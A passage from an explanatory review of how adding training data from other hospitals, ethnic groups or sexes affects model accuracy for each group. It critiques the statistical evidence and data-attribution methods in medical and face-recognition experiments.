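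Many reported changes for small groups fall well short of this. Tan and colleagues also studied hospital admissions in Boston, treating emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources. When they added emergency data to the urgent model, accuracy for Black patients fell by 4.2 points. Only 17 of the 746 urgent admissions were of Black patients, so changing a single prediction would move that accuracy by almost six points. The fall might be real, but 17 admissions are too few to establish it.

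A paired test can detect a difference between two models even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.737 (95% interval 0.686 to 0.785) for a model trained on one screening dataset. Adding abnormal scans from a second collection lowered the AUROC to 0.644 (interval 0.582 to 0.703). The intervals overlap, but a paired test for AUROC gave a p-value of 0.015 after correction for three comparisons.

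That test treats both trained models as fixed. A different random sample of training data might have produced a smaller drop or none, which is why Rolf and colleagues drew ten training sets for each point on their Goodreads curves. Repeated draws don't remove the effect of chance in the test set. Training ten models and testing them all on the same 40 patients averages out variation between training sets, but anything unusual about those patients affects all ten results. A convincing experiment needs repeated training sets and enough test cases in each group.

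### Picking the best of many results

The more mixes researchers try, the better the best one will look by chance. Tan and colleagues chose the best and worst source for each hospital using the same test patients they used to report accuracy. For Black patients, the best source raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, the worst lowered it by 4.1 and the median source raised it by 0.6. If no source had any effect but each measured change had an independent random error of 2.5 points, the best of 12 sources would still show an average gain of about four points and the worst a loss of about four. An error of that size is plausible for groups this small, so the spread between best and worst is weak evidence that the choice of hospital matters.

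The same problem affects their observation that a hospital's own extra data were usually not the best choice. Those data, the control, are one of 12 candidates, so they would come first only one time in 12 if all the candidates were equally good.

The usual remedy is to choose the mix on one set of people and measure its effect on another, but this is hard when groups are small. In the toxic-comment experiment, Rolf and colleagues merged their validation and test sets to give each group more test cases, which left no separate data for choosing settings. They measured an externality's size as the drop from a curve's peak, which tends to come out too large because the peak is the best of many results. This bias is probably small with the large Goodreads test set, but with a few dozen test cases it could account for the whole effect.

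### Influence functions

Training hundreds of models is affordable for a lasso but not for a large neural network. Influence functions estimate what would happen if a developer removed some training examples, using only the model trained on all of them. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, applied them to whole groups. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, ℓᵢ the loss on training example *i*, and *f* the quantity of interest, such as group A's average loss on held-out examples. The predicted change in *f* from removing B's data is

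∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), summed over B's examples.

The sum of gradients measures how strongly B's examples pull on the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a predicted change in the parameters. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in A's loss. A negative result means that removing B's data should lower A's loss, so B's data appear to be hurting performance for A. The estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so once a developer has the individual estimates, computing one for any group takes little extra computation.

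The method requires smooth functions, so *f* can be a loss but not accuracy or AUROC. It also assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss and that removing the examples has only a small effect, which is often untrue when the examples are an entire source group.

In the clinic example, the influence function predicts only a fraction n_A/n of the true shift in the clinic's estimate when B's measurements are removed. If half the measurements come from B, the prediction is half the true shift. With 20 measurements from A and 1,000 from B, the influence function predicts that removing B would lower A's squared error by 0.0015 on average, but removal actually raises it by 0.011. The sign is wrong because the prediction takes the slope of A's error at 1,000 measurements from B, where giving B slightly less weight would help, and extends it in a straight line to zero measurements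 from B.

Influence estimates have worked better on real data than in this example. Koh and colleagues removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples from five datasets and retrained logistic regression models. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means that both lists have the same order, but the predictions were often far too small. The researchers also constructed artificial cases in which the influence estimate had the wrong sign.

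One of Koh and colleagues' case studies comes close to a data externality as defined here. In a set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, workers whose examples improved performance on some genres of text often worsened it on others. They also checked the estimated effect of the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples by removing them and retraining. Overall performance got worse, as they had estimated.

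Newer tests suggest that influence estimates are less reliable for groups of similar examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, built such groups for six combinations of dataset and model and compared the estimates with the results of full retraining. The rank correlation was strong for handwritten digits but near zero on the hardest combinations. Similar examples can stand in for one another, so removing one changes little, but removing all of them changes a lot. This is a concern when a group comes from one hospital or dialect, because its examples probably resemble each other. Adding a term for interactions between pairs of examples raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

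Influence functions also underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by recomputing H for each example as if that example were absent. For logistic regression, this multiplies each example's influence by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ measures how much the example constrains the fit. The corrected predictions closely matched the results of retraining without 0.1% to 5% of the data.

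Neither correction helps much for the clinic, where each changes the prediction by less than 3%. A Newton step, which recomputes H with all of B removed, works better. It gives the clinic's new estimate exactly, and Koh and colleagues found it very accurate in most of their logistic regression experiments. It requires a separate matrix inversion for every group, which is feasible with a dozen hospitals and a small model, but retraining would also take little compute in that case.

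A group's total effect can also hide opposing effects among its members. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) split groups of handwritten digits into two clusters each, and in one group the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. Weighting the clusters separately gave better predictions than rescaling the group's total. For a logistic regression with 30% of its data removed, it raised the share of variation explained from 0.891 to 0.945. This test was easier than predicting the effects of real source groups, because the researchers removed random groups and compared their predictions with a mathematical substitute for retraining.

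### Data Shapley values and datamodels

Data Shapley values come from a method for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set S, which could be its accuracy on group A. The value of example *i* in a training set of *n* examples is

SV(i) = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes *i*. This is the average improvement from adding the example, over all the orders in which the examples could arrive. The same formula works with whole groups in place of examples.

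That averaging can hide harm. Suppose a model's accuracy on group A is 50% with no training data, 80% with A's data, 70% with B's and 78% with both. Adding B's data lowers accuracy on A by 2 points if the model already has A's data, but raises it by 20 points if it doesn't. B's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, +9 points. This is a reasonable way to share credit between data suppliers, but it has the wrong sign as a measure of the effect of adding B's data to A's.

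Group values also depend on how the other data are divided. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a supplier can raise its expected total value by splitting its data between two companies, if returns to data diminish in a typical way. They recommend summing the values of a group's individual examples, which gives the same total however the other data are divided. Their algorithm estimates that sum much faster than earlier ones, but the number of models to train and test still grows slightly faster than the number of examples. For a large training set, this takes far more computation than retraining once without each group.

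Datamodels also begin with many training runs. A researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, records each one's performance, and fits a simple formula that predicts performance from the subset:

predicted performance = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples in the subset.

Each weight wᵢ estimates how much example *i* adds on average, and the same regression with one weight per source group estimates group effects. Once the weights are fitted, predicting the result for a new subset takes almost no computation. But the formula assumes that effects are additive. Fitted to the four accuracies in the example above, it gives B a weight of +9, the same misleading figure as the Shapley value. Adding a term for when both groups are present would fix this, but this approach needs more training runs as the number of groups grows.

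TRAK approximates datamodels using only a few trained models, so it needs less compute. Heo and colleagues tested TRAK and other methods against retraining. On their groups of similar examples, TRAK did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

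## What have experiments on patient data found?

In experiments on medical records and images, adding data from another source has usually improved a model's overall performance, but in a sizeable minority of comparisons it has made performance worse. When researchers have found a likely cause for the decline, it has mostly been something about the hospital or study that supplied the data. The results for ethnic groups are much less certain because many of them are based on very few patients.

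### Removing the largest source of skin images

In the leave-one-out test in *Representation Matters*, removing the SONIC images raised AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, even though SONIC had supplied 44% of the training set. Rolf and colleagues report no margin of error for either figure. Their other skin-lesion experiments used 2,390 test images, about 18% of them malignant. With a similar test set, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.01. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison slightly more precise, but a gain of 0.015 is still close to what chance could produce.

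However, leaving out a study lowered performance on its own images, and leaving out some of the smaller sub-studies also lowered performance on images from others. A few sources contain only benign or only malignant lesions, so the researchers measured accuracy for them because AUROC can't be computed. Those accuracy results are harder to interpret, since they may reflect only a shift in base rates.

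### How pooling X-rays links a disease to a hospital

Compton and colleagues trace the performance losses in their chest X-ray study to a spurious correlation that pooling creates. About 6.8% of the 243,000 images in MIMIC, one of their four image collections, show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% of the 113,000 in NIH, another of the four. When these two are pooled, MIMIC supplies 68% of the images but 92% of the pneumonia cases. A model that can identify an image's source can therefore lower its training loss by predicting pneumonia more readily for MIMIC images, but the source doesn't help identify which MIMIC patients have pneumonia.

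The source of an image is very easy to recognize. A network could tell MIMIC and a third collection, CheXpert, from NIH and the fourth, PadChest, with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of the image. A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of the disease models, which had not been trained to recognize it. This worked even for hospitals that the disease model had never trained on. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease.

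To check whether the models relied on the hospital, Compton and colleagues considered a rule that predicts a diagnosis from the hospital alone. For pneumonia, this rule would label every MIMIC patient sick and every NIH patient healthy. A pooled model that relies on the hospital should become more accurate for the patients this rule labels correctly and less accurate for the rest. That happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which pooling lowered worst-group accuracy. A model that had only become less likely to predict pneumonia would instead improve for healthy patients and get worse for sick ones at both hospitals.

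Adding data from another hospital almost always raised worst-group accuracy in detecting an enlarged heart but often lowered it for pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both conditions varies widely between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier to see, so the model may gain less from using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy also tended to fall more when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

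The researchers then balanced the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower prevalence until both hospitals had the same share of sick patients. This removed most of the harm. In 33 of the 47 harmful comparisons, models trained on balanced data from both hospitals did better than models trained on data from one. But in 26 of the 61 comparisons in which pooling had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy. Based on the researchers' counts for each added hospital, pooling did harm in about 21 of the 108 comparisons after balancing, down from 47.

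Balancing can hurt performance partly because it discards data. Balancing MIMIC and NIH for pneumonia means throwing out about 82% of NIH's healthy images. When the researchers held the size of the training set fixed, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of comparisons, down from 27%. Balancing can also fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The two may still be linked among images that look alike, especially when the hospital is hard to recognize. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was least recognizable in the features of those models.

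The study's main weakness is its measure, worst-group accuracy. The median was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, both worse than a coin toss. Because these diseases are rare, the models probably missed most of the sick patients at one of the hospitals. A lower cut-off would catch many of them and might change the share of harmful comparisons considerably. The 43% also includes falls in accuracy of any size, and each result averages only three training runs.

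### Adding one intensive-care hospital to another

The harm looks milder when measured by AUROC, which avoids the cut-off problem. Shen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They trained each model on 1,500 patients from one hospital, added 1,500 from another, and tested it on 400 patients from the first. They tried logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences such as hourly vital signs). With 12 hospitals, there are 132 ways to add one hospital's data to another's.

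| Model | Largest fall in AUROC | Largest rise | Additions that lowered AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.023 | +0.079 | 23 of 132 |
| LSTM | −0.028 | +0.072 | 22 of 132 |
| Boosted trees | −0.034 | +0.105 | 18 of 132 |

For logistic regression, eight of the 23 drops in performance came from adding data from hospital 188. But whether a hospital's data does harm also depends on the model. At hospital 73, the LSTM got worse with data from eight of the 11 other hospitals, while the boosted trees improved with data from each of the 11.

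Hospital 73 also has the noisiest results. Only 1.9% of its patients died, so a test set of 400 would include about eight deaths. The death rate at most of the other hospitals was 5% to 10%. Even with 30 deaths among 400 patients, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than any of the falls in the table. Each figure averages 25 models and data splits, which reduces the noise considerably, but many of the small falls may still be due to chance.

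Another hospital's data can be a poor replacement for local data but do little harm when added to them. At hospital 458, a model trained only on hospital 73's patients had an AUROC 0.23 lower than a model trained on hospital 458's own patients. When Shen and colleagues added hospital 73's patients to hospital 458's, AUROC fell by 0.009. The model still had 1,500 local patients to learn from. Across all pairs of hospitals, the effect of substituting a hospital's data and the effect of adding them had a correlation of 0.47.

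The paper's clearest loss of accuracy came from census records, where the samples were larger. The researchers trained models on data from 4,000 people in South Dakota, added data from 12,000 in California, and tested how well the models predicted South Dakotans' incomes. Accuracy fell by 2.5% to 3.5% for four of the five types of model. When the researchers kept the ratio between the states fixed and enlarged the whole training set, accuracy rose steadily but never reached the best level from the first design. The steady rise therefore did not mean that the Californian data were harmless.

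### Does a similar hospital make a better source?

A hospital cannot easily train a model on every combination of sources, so Shen and colleagues looked for an easier way to choose among them. They trained a classifier to tell the patients of two hospitals apart. Their similarity score is the average probability the classifier gives that one hospital's patients came from that hospital. A score near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two hospitals, and a score near 1 means they are very different, so a higher score means less similarity, despite the name. Scores from samples of 50 patients closely matched those from 2,000, so two hospitals could compute a score before agreeing to share much data.

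The score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. This change came from training on another hospital's patients alone, not from adding them to the existing training data. Simpler comparisons of the hospitals' age, sex and race mixes, or of their death rates, had no significant correlation with the change.

Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three hospitals to add. With hospital 199's own data, AUROC was 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding the worst three lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the hospitals left it at 0.842. The paper attributes both the rise and the fall to the "worst three" hospitals, but attributing the rise to them must be a slip, because the three most similar hospitals did best according to the sentence before.

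The same paper's results for adding one hospital at a time seem to conflict with this success. The score ranked hospital 167 among the three most similar to hospital 199, but adding it alone lowered the logistic regression's AUROC by 0.023, the largest fall in the grid. The score ranked hospital 443 among the three least similar, but adding it alone raised AUROC by 0.020, more than any other hospital did. Adding three hospitals together may have a different effect from adding each one alone, but it seems at least as likely that the differences are too noisy to support a ranking.

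### Opposite results for ethnic groups

The results for ethnic groups show larger changes but are less reliable. When Shen and colleagues added training data from the three hospitals most similar to hospital 443, worst-group accuracy there rose from 0.583 to 0.833, and the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 0.329 to 0.050. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500 and widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448.

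Accuracy falls from 0.750 to 0.500 when the model gets one more patient wrong in a group of four. Hospital 199 had 2,529 patients, of whom three were Asian, 42 Black and 48 "Other". When the researchers added data from one other hospital at a time, ten of the 11 changes in worst-group accuracy were exact multiples of 0.25, so the worst group in the test set must have been tiny. Shen and colleagues attribute the result to small samples, and the opposite results at the two hospitals shouldn't count as evidence that adding data helps minorities in one place and harms them in another.

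The later study by Tan and colleagues found overall gains alongside losses for some groups at several hospitals besides 458. At hospital 420, extra data raised accuracy overall and for White patients, but sometimes lowered it for Black and "Other" patients. This happened even when the extra records came from hospital 420 itself, so differences between hospitals cannot fully explain it. At hospital 167, every outside source raised the overall AUROC and lowered it for Black patients. The result for Black patients is uncertain, because a test set of 400 there would include only about 29 of them. At a death rate of 5% to 10%, two or three of those patients would have died, and the group's AUROC would depend almost entirely on how the model ranked those two or three.

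In Tan and colleagues' Boston records, the size of the changes depended on the size of the group. When they added outside records to the elective or emergency model, accuracy for White patients, by far the largest group, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. All the changes of more than one point occurred in smaller groups or in the small urgent department. Chance alone would produce this pattern, although real externalities might also be larger for small groups.

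### Rules for choosing a source

Tan and colleagues tested three rules a hospital might use to choose which outside hospital's data to add to help a particular ethnic group. It could choose the hospital where that group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group most resemble its own. For the second and third rules, the researchers added data only from patients in that group, up to 1,000 of them.

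None of the three rules reliably predicted how a group's accuracy would change. With logistic regression, the change had no significant relationship with the group's share, its number of patients, or a version of the similarity score computed within the group. Boosted trees gave much the same result. With the LSTM, all three rules predicted the changes for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

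These tests could easily have missed a modest effect. Each hospital has only about a dozen possible sources, so a correlation there has to reach roughly 0.6 to be significant. Shen and colleagues' similarity score had a correlation of magnitude 0.3 across all 12 hospitals, and a correlation that weak would usually not be significant at any one of them. Noise in the accuracy of small groups weakens the correlations further. The results therefore show that the rules are poor guides in practice, but not that a group's representation makes no difference.

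The supporting tables for Boston seem to pair one group's share with another group's accuracy changes. For instance, the rows labelled "Asian" contain the accuracy changes that the main table gives for Black patients. Matching Black patients' share with their own accuracy changes gives a correlation of about −0.25 across nine comparisons, so the mistake does not seem to have hidden a working rule for predicting accuracy changes from a group's share.

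The changes in accuracy tracked mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of patients the model predicts will die and the share who do. When an added source narrowed this gap for an ethnic group, the model's accuracy for that group tended to rise. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing sources that narrow the gap.

Some of that correlation is close to automatic. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients die and the model flags four of them and nobody else. The six missed deaths produce both an error rate of 6% and a discrepancy of six percentage points. The two numbers are nearly equal whenever nearly all the mistakes are missed deaths, and they differ only when the model also flags survivors. If it flags the same four patients and six survivors, the discrepancy is zero but the error rate is 12%.

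The rule also saves no work over trial and error. To compute the discrepancy, a hospital has to train a model with each candidate source and compare its predictions with the true outcomes of local patients. It could use the same predictions and outcomes to measure accuracy directly. Mean discrepancy is more useful for diagnosis, since it can show that a group's losses come from predicting too few or too many deaths, which the hospital may be able to fix without new data.

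### Adding data and recalibrating

One such fix is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of death, about 20% die. Tan and colleagues held back 200 patients from the same mix as the training set and used them to fit a curve that converts the model's scores into observed death rates. They used isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never goes down.

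The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first without calibration and then with it. "Best", "median" and "worst" refer to the source that the researchers added.

| Added source | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 → +3.4 | +6.1 → +8.7 | +2.3 → +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 → +1.5 | +1.2 → +0.1 | +0.7 → +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 → −5.9 | −3.4 → −13.0 | −3.4 → +1.2 |

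Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data addition with calibration gives the highest gains in the best case and better results in the worst case. Their results fully support this only for White patients. For "Other" patients, calibration improved the best case but increased the worst-case loss from 3.4 points to 13. For Black patients, calibration made both cases slightly worse.

A likely reason is that all patients share one curve, and white patients, who are the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals, mostly determine its shape. At a death rate of 5% to 10%, the 200 patients would also include only 10 to 20 deaths, very few for fitting a flexible curve. Fitting a separate curve for each group would avoid the first problem but make the second much worse.

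The researchers also argue that choosing the right data matters more than calibration, because the best source without calibration nearly always beat the worst source with it. That comparison favours data selection, because a hospital choosing a source in advance could not know which would turn out best.

### Is it the hospital or the patients?

Adding records from another hospital changes who is in the training set, but it also changes how the data were recorded, which treatments patients received and how many patients died. For example, 53% of hospital 443's patients are Black, so adding its records to data from a hospital with mostly White patients brings in many more Black patients along with these other differences. If accuracy for Black patients then changes, the experiment cannot show whether the additional Black patients or another difference between the hospitals caused it.

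Tan and colleagues' experiment adding data from a single ethnic group comes closest to separating the effects of ethnicity and hospital. If shared ethnicity mattered most, adding Black patients from other hospitals should have reliably improved performance for Black patients, but it did not. The results depended more on the test hospital. Almost any extra data improved performance at hospitals 443 and 252, while performance at hospitals 199 and 73 improved little or got worse. The number of patients added varied widely because most of the groups had far fewer than 1,000 members. A cleaner experiment would add equal numbers of Black and White patients from one outside hospital, then repeat this with several hospitals.

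*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) looked for differences within single hospitals by testing 117 chest X-ray models on MIMIC and on CheXpert. It found no significant race difference in AUROC for any model on either dataset. The median difference on MIMIC was 0.060, compared with about 0.046 expected by chance. The test was not very sensitive, because a difference on MIMIC typically had to exceed 0.08 to be significant. Still, the result suggests that gaps between racial groups in data pooled across hospitals may partly reflect which hospitals the patients attended.

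The results were different for sex, where AUROC did not differ significantly between men and women in any model on either collection. But with the same cut-off for both sexes, 93 of the 117 models on MIMIC had significantly different false positive rates (the share of healthy people wrongly flagged as sick) for men and women. The models ranked patients about equally well within each sex but gave one sex systematically higher scores. Separate cut-offs could reduce the gap in false positive rates, while more data from either sex might not.

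### Do more images of women help women?

Small samples are less of a problem in comparisons between men and women, because both groups are large. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) drew attention to how the balance of men and women in training images affects diagnosis in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. Most of this research varies the ratio of men to women, often with the total amount of data fixed, so it mainly measures the effect of replacing one sex's data with the other's.

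In one brain imaging study, models were more accurate when the training data was balanced by sex, as one would expect. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* examines models that learn the typical range of brain measurements, so that doctors can see how far a patient differs from it. Errors rose when one sex outnumbered the other by four to one, and rose about two to three times as much at ten to one. They tended to be lower for whichever sex was in the majority.

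Chest X-rays do not follow this pattern. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) varied the share of women in the training set for six diseases in two collections, NIH and CheXpert. In most cases, models did not perform better for each sex when it was in the majority, as they would have if imbalance alone caused the gap between the sexes. On NIH, models detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, better in men whatever the share of women in training, while on CheXpert the trend was reversed. Because the gap changes direction between collections, anatomy is unlikely to explain it.

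Chest drains might explain the gap between men and women. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain, and a model can learn to spot the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) counted the drains in the NIH and CheXpert collections. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, more men than women had a drain, which would make the disease easier to detect in men. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with pneumothorax. Among patients without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, which would cause more false alarms for men. Each difference matches the direction of the gap in that collection. If drains are the cause, adding women's images with the same pattern of drains would do little to close the gap.

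*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* argues that sex can also become a shortcut in photoacoustic imaging, which combines laser light and ultrasound. One network identified a person's sex from images of the calf with an AUROC of 0.75, almost as well as another network identified blocked leg arteries (0.79). If the disease is more common among the men in a training set, a model can use signs of sex to predict it. Equal numbers of men and women would not prevent this unless the disease were also equally common in both. However, the samples were small, and the interval for the sex classifier's AUROC runs from 0.52 to 0.94.

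Balancing can also help women in one dataset and hurt men in another. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* used clinical records instead of images. For coronary artery disease, training on equal numbers of men and women raised accuracy for women from 85.5% to 89.7% and cut the share of sick women the models missed from 25% to 5%. For heart failure, it lowered accuracy for men from 84.8% to 73.6%. A smaller sample does not explain the loss, because the balanced heart-failure set had 272 records and the original had 209. The researchers suggest that some signs may indicate disease in one sex but its absence in the other, in which case a pooled model would have the same problem as the single line fitted to two groups.

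For skin cancer, the gap between the sexes depends partly on the model. In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025), logistic regression was about equally accurate for women and men, at 68.2% and 68.4%. A neural network reached 65.0% for women and 68.7% for men, a statistically significant difference. In the newer *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, a standard network trained only on women did better for women, while training on both sexes could modestly reduce performance. Two alternative training methods reduced the gap for some mixes of men and women but not all.

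In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues split skin-lesion patients at age 55 and fitted a formula for how each group's loss varied with the size and mix of the training set. Images from older patients improved performance for younger patients, but images from younger patients did almost nothing for older ones. One possible reason is that 31% of the older group's lesions were malignant, compared with 8% of the younger group's. The older group supplied about three quarters of all malignant examples, so a model for younger patients would have far fewer to learn from without that group's images.

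## What have experiments on face recognition found?

Face recognition experiments give firmer evidence than hospital records because their test sets often contain thousands of image pairs for each racial group. Adding one group's faces to the training data has nearly always improved recognition for the other groups too. But it has not always narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups, and some of the training sets that produced the smallest gaps gave worse results for every group.

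### How a face recognition model is trained and scored

A developer trains a neural network to identify the people in a set of photographs, then removes the final layer, which picks out the individual. The remaining network converts any photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that describes the face. The system measures how similar two photographs' embeddings are and declares that they show the same person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It makes a false match when it accepts two different people and a missed match when it rejects two photographs of one person. A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

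The people in the test set do not appear in the training set, so the network has to rely on general features of faces. If it learns from one group's photographs to ignore lighting or head position, that can help it recognize everyone. But if it trained on few faces from a group, it may give different members of that group similar embeddings and confuse them.

### Adding one racial group at a time

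In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) started with faces from a single racial group and added people from another in steps. As a control, they added more people from the first group instead. They did this with three types of network and three datasets. The largest dataset, BUPT, supplied 5,000 people from each of four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The other two, VMER and BFW, supplied about 400 and 180 people per group.

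Adding faces from any group raised within-group AUROC for every group, in every combination of dataset and network. Adding a previously missing group did not reduce performance for the group already in the training data. The group with the lowest initial AUROC gained much more from its own faces than from those of other groups.

Which group's faces were most useful depended on the dataset. In VMER, each group gained most from additional faces of its own, although this advantage shrank as the initial training set grew. In BUPT, African and Caucasian faces helped more than Asian or Indian faces did, even when the test faces were Asian or Indian.

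More data did not always make the results more equal. In BUPT, adding African faces narrowed the widest gap in AUROC between groups, because the African group had started with the lowest score. Adding Caucasian faces widened that gap, because the Caucasian group had started with the highest score and improved further. No group lost accuracy in either case.

Hong and colleagues suggest that large networks have enough capacity to learn from a new group without performing worse on the old one. Their experiment supports this only for fairly small training sets. Larger sets might give different results, since outside data in the clinic example did harm only once a group had plenty of its own, and some companies train on more than 100 million images. They also trained every model for 50 passes over its data, so adding faces lengthened the training, which may account for part of the gains. Within-group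 AUROC also would not show whether one group's false matches had increased at a shared threshold.

### Training on one group

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained four types of network on one BUPT group at a time and tested them on RFW, a companion dataset with 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

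| Training faces | Network | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | ArcFace | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| African | CenterLoss | 73.7 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| African | SphereFace | 82.2 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| African | VGGFace2 | 79.1 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Asian | ArcFace | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Asian | CenterLoss | 56.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
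| Asian | SphereFace | 58.6 | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Asian | VGGFace2 | 57.7 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Caucasian | ArcFace | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Caucasian | CenterLoss | 66.7 | 72.3 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Caucasian | SphereFace | 68.4 | 75.4 | 87.2 | 79.0 |
| Caucasian | VGGFace2 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 77.1 |
| Indian | ArcFace | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Indian | CenterLoss | 58.6 | 66.5 | 71.1 | 71.6 |
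| Indian | SphereFace | 62.5 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| Indian | VGGFace2 | 59.9 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

All four networks recognized Asian and Indian faces better after training on African or Caucasian faces than after training on the group being tested. The photographs may explain this. The face usually fills much more of the frame in BUPT's Asian and Indian images than in the test images, so a network trained on them is tested on faces at an unfamiliar scale. But Hong and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for face size, so the images probably differ in other ways too.

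### Changing the mix of faces

Gwilliam and colleagues then fixed the training set at 5,000 people with 18 photographs each and varied the mix of the four groups. They compared an even mix, the four single-group sets and 84 distributions in between. They measured inequality by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero when all four are equal. These are some of the results for ArcFace.

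| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |

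The balanced training set gave neither the most equal accuracies nor the highest average. The researchers highlight the second row, where a few more African faces reduced the variance without changing the average. That comparison is fragile because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the test pairs alone. A very similar mix, with 28% African faces, had a variance of 12.2.

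The last two rows differ by much more than chance would explain. The mix of African and Asian faces gave the most equal accuracies of all 89 training sets, but every group did worse than with the balanced set, and Caucasian accuracy fell by almost nine points. The mix of African and Caucasian faces raised accuracy for all four groups, including the two missing from the training set, but accuracy varied more between groups than with the balanced set. A developer who wanted the smallest gap would choose the first mix, although every group would do better with the second.

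These comparisons kept the total fixed, so they measure the effect of reallocating data among groups and do not show that any group's faces did harm. In a smaller experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues started with ten photographs of each of 2,500 people per group, then added 12,500 photographs from one group. Adding five photographs of each existing person nearly always raised accuracy more than adding ten photographs of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the existing Caucasian people improved accuracy about as much for African faces as for Caucasian ones.

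### Removing Caucasian faces

Another way to narrow a gap is to remove training data from the group with the highest accuracy. In *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) tried this with a network that applies partly different filters to each racial group. They gradually removed Caucasian people from the BUPT training data and kept the 7,000 people in each of the other groups. The last column is the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies.

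| Caucasian people in training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 94.77 | 94.87 | 96.20 | 94.98 | 0.58 |
| 5,000 | 94.67 | 94.55 | 96.53 | 95.40 | 0.79 |
| 3,500 | 94.52 | 94.45 | 96.48 | 95.32 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 94.28 | 94.47 | 95.45 | 95.13 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 92.27 | 92.32 | 92.63 | 93.37 | 0.44 |

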